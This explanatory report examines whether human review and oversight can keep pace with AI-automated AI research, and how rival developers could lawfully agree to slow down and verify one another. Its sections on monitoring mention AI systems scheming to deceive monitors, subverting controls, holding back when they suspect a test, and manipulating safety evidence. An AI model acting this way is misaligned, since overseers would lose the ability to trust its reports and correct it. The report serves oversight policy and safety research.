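Late announcements also limited how much the pauses could influence the rest of the industry. OpenAI described its two-week pause when it was apparently already over, and Anthropic described its own after most training had resumed. In September OpenAI announced a pause while it was in force, but took 22 days to announce that it had ended. A rival willing to slow down only if the others did would have had outdated information each time.

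Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictable pacing would mean that a developer says in advance which events will make it stop and what it must show before it restarts. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a small example. Pacing would be verifiable only if someone outside the company could confirm that training had stopped. Adler also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, and without them a pause only postpones the next incident.

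The OpenAI employee known as roon asked whether the pauses were a success for the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and said that next time the companies should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events". That would be a harder decision than either leader faced in August, because the company would have no attack to point to when shareholders asked about the delay, and its rivals would have no incident of their own to make them stop too.

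## Whether human review can keep up with automated AI research

People rarely pause AI research. They exercise most of their authority over it in routine reviews, where someone reads the code, checks the result of an experiment and approves the next experiment. A developer could probably halve the time its staff spend on these reviews without changing its safety framework.

### How approval becomes the slowest step

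Suppose one research cycle takes ten days. Planning an experiment, writing the code and running it take eight days, and people spend the other two reviewing the result. A rival that skipped the review would finish each cycle in eight days, 1.25 times as fast.

If AI makes the first eight days of work ten times faster while review still takes two days, the cycle takes 2.8 days, and review fills 71% of it. A rival that skips review needs only 0.8 days, so it moves 3.5 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times before the speedup. In the games between two developers, this larger advantage raises the payoff from racing against a careful rival, which can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

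Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Even infinitely fast AI could make the careful developer's cycle only five times faster, because the two days of review would remain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has reached this limit, with human code review now the bottleneck. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic makes only the conditional claim that review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

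A developer that wants to keep human review without falling behind its competitors has a few options, each with a drawback. It could hold review at a fifth of the cycle, but people would then have to check the same amount of work in 0.2 days, or under five hours. It could instead review each result while the next cycle runs. This adds no delay, but the AI would complete two and a half more cycles on top of a result before anyone had finished checking it, so people would be deciding whether to undo work rather than whether to allow it. Hiring more reviewers would let the developer check more results at once, but may not make any one check shorter.

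Skipping review saves two days per cycle, but unreviewed work could cancel that gain by causing an average of two lost days per cycle, for example through a 5% chance of a 40-day stop. OpenAI's largest training run stopped for about that long in the summer of 2026. A developer that expected such accidents would keep its reviewers out of self-interest, but it would lack that reason if it expected the harm to fall on others or thought its AI made such mistakes less often.

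### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI has sped up research at a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

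The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines scores from many tests. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

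When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people who see only public models would miss part of the acceleration.

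METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. This is the least certain part of the assessment, and METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The overall result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic announced five days later that it had.

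Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely can't tell how another expert would have interpreted it.

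According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't see whether they included the time people spend checking AI's work. If code review was the constraint earlier in the year, Anthropic may since have found a way to speed it up, or review may limit engineers' output without much limiting the progress of models.

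Public and private versions of the same judgment can also differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

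### What the developers' own figures count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic accepted, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generates half of new code at Google. These figures don't measure the share of decisions made by AI. An engineer gives up very little authority by specifying a program exactly and having Claude type it, but a lot by writing a tenth of the code by hand and approving the rest unread.

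Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends adjusting such estimates for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy.

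Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold figure implies if other work limits how much code is useful. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work. Then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or engineers may be giving each piece of code less thought. The second possibility would be the worrying one for human authority, and a count of lines can't rule it out. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept his model.

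Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, comes closer to measuring authority. It covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, adds that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

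To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anyone who uses the numbers to assess how much authority people have passed to Claude is therefore relying partly on Claude's judgment.

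| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Who wrote the code | Who decided what to build, and how carefully anyone checked it |
| Eight times as much code per engineer | Quantity | Quality and usefulness |
| Four times as much output | Staff's own estimates | Errors in those estimates |
| Claude leads 26% of AI research | How much of the work Claude directs, as rated by Claude | Whether people could still spot a mistake and reverse it |
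| Progress 1.9 times as fast | Growth in test scores | Who made the decisions |

The gains shrink from eightfold to fourfold to about twofold as the measure moves from typing toward finished models. This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. The pattern doesn't show that human review is holding progress back, because limited computing power also delays experiments and the figures come from different months.

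People still mostly set the direction of the research. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. In about a week, two researchers found methods that closed 23% of the gap. Claude agents then closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

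### How much of the work people still see

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家. An automatic monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about 1 in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Another system scans the records afterward. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person.

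Nobody could review all of this by hand. If a person needed ten seconds per decision, a billion decisions would keep more than 17,000 full-time reviewers busy for a month. Many of those decisions are trivial, so reviewing 50 transcripts a week could be enough if a monitor reliably picked the right ones. But the transcripts it flags reveal little about what it misses, so to find that out, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of those it did not flag.

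Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow this gap because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not tolerate. Researchers freed from routine coding could also spend that time on oversight, though they could instead spend it on making models more capable.

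The same changes can also leave human review further behind. AI produces more work to check and may produce results that people find hard to follow. Researchers who no longer build systems themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's essay said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Under the gradual disempowerment argument, whole occupations would lose skills in this way.

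Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, defines "AI Handoff" in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) as the process by which people "hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems". Such a handoff can happen inside a company's research division long before anyone proposes to let AI govern a country. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's later report, *Handoff at frontier AI companies*, warned of the risks and called for governments to quickly get a much better view of them through reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated.

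Such reports would fill a gap, because public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. METR's assessment is the fullest so far, but it covers only one company, which agreed to admit METR and could remove what it liked. Independent tests of public models can't fully replace inside access. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

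A government would learn too little from a single figure for how much AI research is automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies confidentially report how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert controls, and how they divide computing power and research spending. It would also help to know how often people reject what AI proposes. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the AI is very good or that nobody is reading its proposals. A company could find out which by planting errors in the proposals and counting how many its reviewers catch.

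### AI systems as reviewers

People could set the goals and limits and have AI systems check other AI systems at machine speed, much as the owner of a large business relies on auditors instead of reading every receipt. In the worked example, if AI also did the review ten times faster, the whole cycle would take one day, and skipping review would again make a rival only a quarter faster. Monitoring needs computing power, in OpenAI's case about 20% of the amount used by the systems it monitors, but that is a far smaller handicap than waiting two days for a person.

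This is the idea behind the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for aligned AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of it. The plan does not require every AI to be safe. In the discussion of Barak's 2025 post *Six thoughts on AI safety*, one participant argued that some detection would always be necessary if most AI systems were aligned and a small fraction were not.

Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review. The result is weaker evidence for replacing human review, because the test did not count bugs that people had caught and Claude might have missed.

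An AI reviewer could also share the faults of the AI it checks, or be deceived by it. Hobbhahn (2026), who runs Apollo, warns in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. Hobbhahn is especially concerned about scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, and that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

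In its own policy, Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or AI, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. But it recommends that, once AI research is highly automated, developers treat much of their safety evidence as possibly manipulated by the systems that helped produce it. If developers follow that advice, people will have to verify some of the evidence by other means, which will take up part of the time that AI reviewers saved.

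Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path, and Mowshowitz notes that even a better path would need the cap on progress that Barak doesn't know how to set. Speed matters to the plan because monitoring could fall behind. If capabilities advanced at twice their old pace while monitoring methods stayed at theirs, monitoring would fall another year behind every year. AI can speed up work on monitoring too, but Chan and colleagues point out that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure.

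AI reviewers can keep up with automated research, at least when checking for ordinary errors. But they don't yet give developers enough reason to trust the AI systems involved, and a developer in a close race has a strong incentive to act as though they did.

### Which decisions people can afford to keep

Having people make rare decisions slows development only a little. These include whether to start a large training run, release a model, give agents new permissions or let a new model help build its successor. Suppose a generation of models takes 120 days, five of which go to such decisions. A rival that skipped them would be about 4% faster. If AI tripled the speed of everything else, the generation would take 43 days and the rival's advantage would be 13%. That would be noticeable in a close race, but it is far smaller than a 3.5-fold advantage.

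Limits that people set in advance add little time to each research cycle, and the power to stop a run takes time only when someone uses it. A company could let automatic monitors stop dangerous work immediately and require a person's approval to restart it. It would have to reserve that rule for serious alarms, because more than 21,000 blocked actions a month would overwhelm the people approving restarts.

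People can't approve every experiment, code change or agent action nearly as fast as automated research generates them. A developer that required this approval would soon lose to one that didn't, unless its rivals had to do the same or the errors it avoided were very damaging.

Choosing what to research takes people little time today, but they may not stay better at it than AI. Anthropic studied 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the person's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgment overall. But if AI did become better at choosing, a company that left the choice to people would fall behind even if those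 people chose instantly.

The quick decisions also depend on some of the time-consuming work. A committee that approves a release based on tests that AI designed, ran and summarized has final authority but may be unable to tell when it should refuse. Random checks would give it some independent evidence. If people spent two days checking one cycle in 50, the average 0.8-day cycle would take only 5% longer. Over 1,000 cycles, they would examine 20 and have an 88% chance of finding a fault that affected a tenth of all cycles, assuming they recognized it. If an AI did something dangerous in only one cycle, they would have a 2% chance of examining that cycle.

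## Whether competitors can agree to slow down and check one another

A developer could keep even its slowest human checks if its rivals kept theirs too. Developers could agree to this, but an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly may be illegal in the United States. Even a lawful agreement would achieve little if a company could break it in secret.

### Why agreeing to go slower can break the law

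Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", meaning they don't ask whether the agreement did any good. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and agreeing to produce less. Courts judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

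If four carmakers agree on a common crash test, buyers can compare cars more easily and each company can still build whatever it likes, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason and allow it. If they agree to release new models only every third year, each has promised not to win customers from the others by improving faster. A common test of whether AI models accept shutdown resembles the crash test. A joint promise to wait 90 days before using a new model for research is closer to the agreement on release dates, even if the companies' only motive is safety.

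Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that courts might see coordinated limits on AI releases as a restraint on output, and so possibly as illegal per se, and that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason. Much of this stems from a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that defense. A company can defend a restraint by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

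That is awkward for AI developers, because their main argument for a shared slowdown is that competition itself has become dangerous. They could instead argue that customers can't judge how safe a model is, and that a common standard would help them compare models. That argument works well for shared safety tests but much less well for limits on the pace of development.

Encouragement from officials isn't a reliable defense either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices, although the companies said the government had known of the program and approved. White House approval alone could not make an agreement to slow AI development lawful.

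### The suit over the September statements

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic*, who want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers, allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the agreement largely came about on September 12, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

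*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the antitrust complaint against the AI companies describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, whereas most antitrust plaintiffs have to infer a secret deal from prices or leaked emails. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver, which the complaint presents as evidence that he knew the legal risk. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, which the complaint presents as evidence of intent.

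The public statements alone seem a weak basis for the case. An executive who agrees with an essay has expressed an opinion, and the essay did not say how much slower any company should go. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, gave the plaintiffs a stronger fact on September 15, when he confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That looks like ordinary safety cooperation if they were comparing ways to contain AI agents, but it looks much worse if they were discussing when to train their next models.

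The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which makes a slowdown hard to see. But the legal comparison is with how fast the models would have improved without an agreement, so an agreement could have slowed progress even if the models improved faster than they did last year.

The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Suppose a slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. Over six months, 10 million subscribers would lose $60 million, which would be tripled to $180 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four companies. Firms with billions in quarterly revenue could afford that, but their lawyers may still tell researchers not to call their counterparts at a rival.

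The suit is less than three months old, and its allegations are unproven. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. He disagrees with Amodei more about who may respond to the danger than about the danger itself.

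### A waiver, and a bill that goes further

Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The two positions are compatible, because a developer can improve its own safeguards or admit inspectors without anyone's permission. It needs legal protection mainly when it wants to agree with rivals on how fast they will all develop AI.

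Even then, a waiver from the antitrust agencies would not fully protect the companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can say they won't sue, but private plaintiffs and state authorities could still sue. The plaintiffs in *Buist* are private, so only Congress could have protected the companies from a suit like theirs.

On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would protect two kinds of cooperation among companies. Companies could share information and assistance to deal with certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

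Two of the risks listed in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) are close to the concerns behind final human authority. One is that AI might substantially reduce the ability of a developer, auditor or government to oversee it, contain it or shut it down. The other is that AI might improve itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of such a loss of control, or of attacks on critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. A pact to slow automated AI research could therefore qualify under the Act.

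The bill's sponsors have promoted it mostly for purposes other than slowing AI development. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, begins with Chinese companies copying American models, and cites 24,000 fraudulent accounts that harvested more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. Google's endorsement, published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), praised clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and developing standards and benchmarks, but did not mention slowing down.

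The protection for a slowdown also has limits. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any other purpose. A slowdown that also saved each of them billions of dollars in computing might fail that test. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include dangerous AI development by China, so an administration opposed to a slowdown could argue that the agreement would let China catch up.

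The bill sets few other conditions. Companies have to notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval, and the notice stays secret. The bill doesn't require an end date, an inspector or a chance for smaller companies to take part. Its explicit ban on using the law for price-fixing and boycotts applies to the section on sharing information but not to the one on delays, which relies on the requirement of an exclusive safety purpose to prevent them.

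Supporters have sought an exemption in more than one way. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed one similar to the Senate bill's. It would protect exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, whereas the Senate bill would also expressly protect agreements to delay. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy legislation. But when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued, they wrote that Congress had still not enacted an exemption.

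The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the exemption they wanted as "broad", while Amodei had called his waiver "narrow". His description fits a waiver for conversations about safety, but not permission to carry out a coordinated slowdown.

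### The fear of a cartel

Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training new models and agree to train half as often. Each saves $10 billion. They can keep their prices up without discussing them, because customers who would have left for a better model have none to switch to. Subscribers pay the same for slower improvement, and patients wait longer for any medicines the better models would have helped find.

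An ordinary cartel is fragile because each member gains by cheating and the others struggle to detect it. Inspectors verifying an AI slowdown would solve that problem for the companies if they told each one how fast its rivals were training. And since hardly anyone outside the companies can judge what speed is safe, it would be hard to tell whether they had chosen a pace for safety or for profit.

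A chief executive who truly fears AI could sincerely come to believe that the safe speed is the one his company can best afford. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

A close precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back competition in pollution controls. The alleged agreement concerned the pace of technical progress, not prices. The carmakers had presented their joint work as cooperation against smog, and they settled without admitting guilt.

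There are reasons to doubt that AI companies could profit much from such a pact. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that pacing appeals to firms only when they have something to fear. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, and they would have to pay for much of it even if they trained less. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so customers could soon switch if the leaders stopped advancing. Unfortunately, the competitors that would make a cartel fail would also make a sincere safety pact fail if it left them out.

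The concern that an agreement to slow down would create a cartel is a better reason to design the agreement carefully than to reject it. The agreement would be less like a cartel if someone other than the companies set the pace, if newcomers could join on equal terms, if it expired unless renewed, and if members had to use the extra time for safety work. The companies would also have to remain free to compete on price and everything else the limit didn't cover.

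### What companies can already do

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gathered for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption. The most common view was that the rule of reason can already separate real safety cooperation from collusion, but that agency guidance would help. One expert warned of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case in objecting even to asking courts to weigh safety against competition. This expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The panel was selected and may not represent the profession, but its members came from across the political spectrum.

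The Just Security article replies that uncertainty about antitrust law already stops useful work. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors in late 2024. Companies can ask for a letter stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan, but the answer often takes months. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter Chinese copying of their models. People who helped develop the proposal behind the Schiff and Banks bill wrote the article, so they have a stake in the argument, but they also have a good precedent. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not block the sharing of information about cyberattacks, yet companies remained unsure enough that Congress passed a law in 2015.

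Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on what the companies want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks they have more room to coordinate than the waiver debate suggests, because existing routes offer different degrees of protection. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources among the possible forms of cooperation. All of these leave each company free to decide how fast to develop its models.

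The safest way for competitors to get a common limit on the pace of development is to ask for a law. US courts generally protect lobbying from antitrust suits, even when competitors lobby together for a rule that would benefit them. If Congress required a 90-day wait, companies that obeyed would be following the law, not an agreement. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", but it too accepts that safety talks can take place if properly structured.

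A developer can also slow down by itself, as Anthropic is doing with its 14-day wait, and its rivals can copy it. Courts don't treat similar behavior as an agreement without further evidence. The antitrust risk grows if a company tells a rival "We'll wait 60 days if you will," because that sounds like a proposed pact, and the FTC has taken action against companies merely for inviting a competitor to collude. Asking developers how long they would wait would be less risky if it were done under a statute or by a neutral standards body.

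As a middle option, standards bodies can develop common tests and monitoring methods, especially if outsiders have a real say and no company has to use the results. A standard for measuring a model's skill at cyberattacks would probably be lawful, but one that set when each company could start its next training run would carry most of the legal risk of a direct agreement.

Penalties make racing less attractive, but competitors can break the law by punishing one of their own. If three developers persuaded chip suppliers to stop selling to a fourth that had trained too fast, that would look like a group boycott. Private agreements are therefore better suited to finding out which developers are careful than to punishing careless ones.

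### What an inspector would have to see

Each proposed shared limit requires different evidence to verify. A limit on training requires records of how much computing power was used and what the chips were doing. A ceiling on capability requires tests of each company's best model, even if the company keeps it private. A rule that safeguards must be adequate requires someone to examine them.

Much of the research on verification focuses on treaties between countries, but the methods apply to companies too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and channels for employees to report violations. It recommends overlapping methods because each can fail.

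Computing power is the easiest to observe. Chip makers know how many advanced chips they have sold and to whom, and large data centers are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 of them use 150 megawatts, enough to show up in power contracts and in satellite images of cooling equipment. But satellite images and electricity bills don't show whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A fixed limit on computing power also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If better algorithms tripled what developers could get from each chip every year, a company that stayed within the limit would have nine times as much effective computing power after two years.

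To see what the chips are doing, inspectors need records from inside the data center. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would check the fingerprints against that record and repeat parts of the training to confirm it. They could do this with a random sample of chips. If a secret run used 2% of a company's chips, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used 0.2%, the chance would be 18%.

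Those odds apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. A company could rent others through a subsidiary or a foreign cloud provider. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. A company can also make its AI more capable without a large training run, by giving an existing model better tools or more computing time for each task.

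Inspectors can test what a model is able to do, but they need access to the right model. Developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, so testing only public models would miss the systems that matter most for automated research. Inspectors also need to get the model to do its best. A company could prepare it badly, and a model that suspected it was being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 usually did, could hold back. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, which is a serious problem for a capability ceiling because a company gets permission to continue by scoring low.

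Safeguards are harder to quantify. Evaluators with the same access as employees can read logs, talk to staff and try to get past the monitors, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. This is probably the best method available, but evaluators only see the system as it was during their visit. They may also depend on the company's staff to tell them where to look, and the company may control what they can publish.

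Employees can reveal what instruments cannot detect, such as a project that managers have hidden from inspectors. If 50 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If automated research lets five people do the same work, the chance falls to 10%. Automation would therefore make a slowdown seem more urgent while removing some of the people who could report a breach.

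The proposed wait before a new model may help develop its successors is easier to check than most other limits. AI agents leave records of which model they used, so an evaluator could search the research systems for use of the new model during the wait. The rules would have to define a new model precisely, or a company could treat a much improved version as the old one. They would also have to cover training data, because a company could otherwise technically comply while having the new model write exercises for customers' products and then training its successor on them.

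If checks happen only every three months, a cheater could gain as much time before being caught as now separates the best closed models from the best open-weight one. Continuous records would be far better, but companies don't want rivals to learn their methods, and antitrust law gives them another reason not to share their plans. An independent inspector can help with both problems by reviewing the details and telling the other companies only whether each one complied. This helps rivals trust one another without giving them enough information to coordinate prices or copy a training method.

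### Perplexity as a common measure

Companies would also need a shared scale if they wanted to limit capability. OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If the correct tokens in a passage of N tokens received probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

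perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. A model that alternates between 1/2 and 1/8 also scores 4, because perplexity uses the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 1/4 in both cases. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

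Perplexity has advantages. A computer can calculate it easily without anyone grading answers, and it tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. It is also hard for a model to get a very good score on fresh text without being good at predicting it. Inspectors could use text written after training finished, so that the model could not have memorized it.

Perplexity scores are comparable only if every model is tested on the same text. A legal form is easier to predict than a poem, and a model trained mostly on computer code will do better on code. The scores also depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model reads a 100-word passage as 100 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 1/4. Another splits every word into two tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 1/2. Both models consider the whole passage equally likely,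 but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Inspectors could fix this by measuring total uncertainty per character instead of per token.

Competitors could not easily fix the weak link between how well a model predicts text and how dangerous it is. For example, one token in 10,000 in the test passage might require dangerous knowledge of virology. If a model raised the probability it gave those tokens from 1/100 to 1/2 and stayed the same on everything else, its perplexity would fall only from 4 to about 3.998, because averaging over the whole passage would hide the alarming new skill.

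Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. It can make a model much better at solving long problems or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and it sometimes makes those predictions worse. Perplexity is therefore most useful for comparing models after their first stage of training, before they gain much of what makes them effective agents.

OpenAI wants a limit on how smart AI becomes relative to people, but perplexity has no natural point at which a model is as smart as a person. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models beat people at this task, but nobody would conclude that those models were generally smarter than people. Companies could still pick a perplexity limit, but they would need other tests to justify it.

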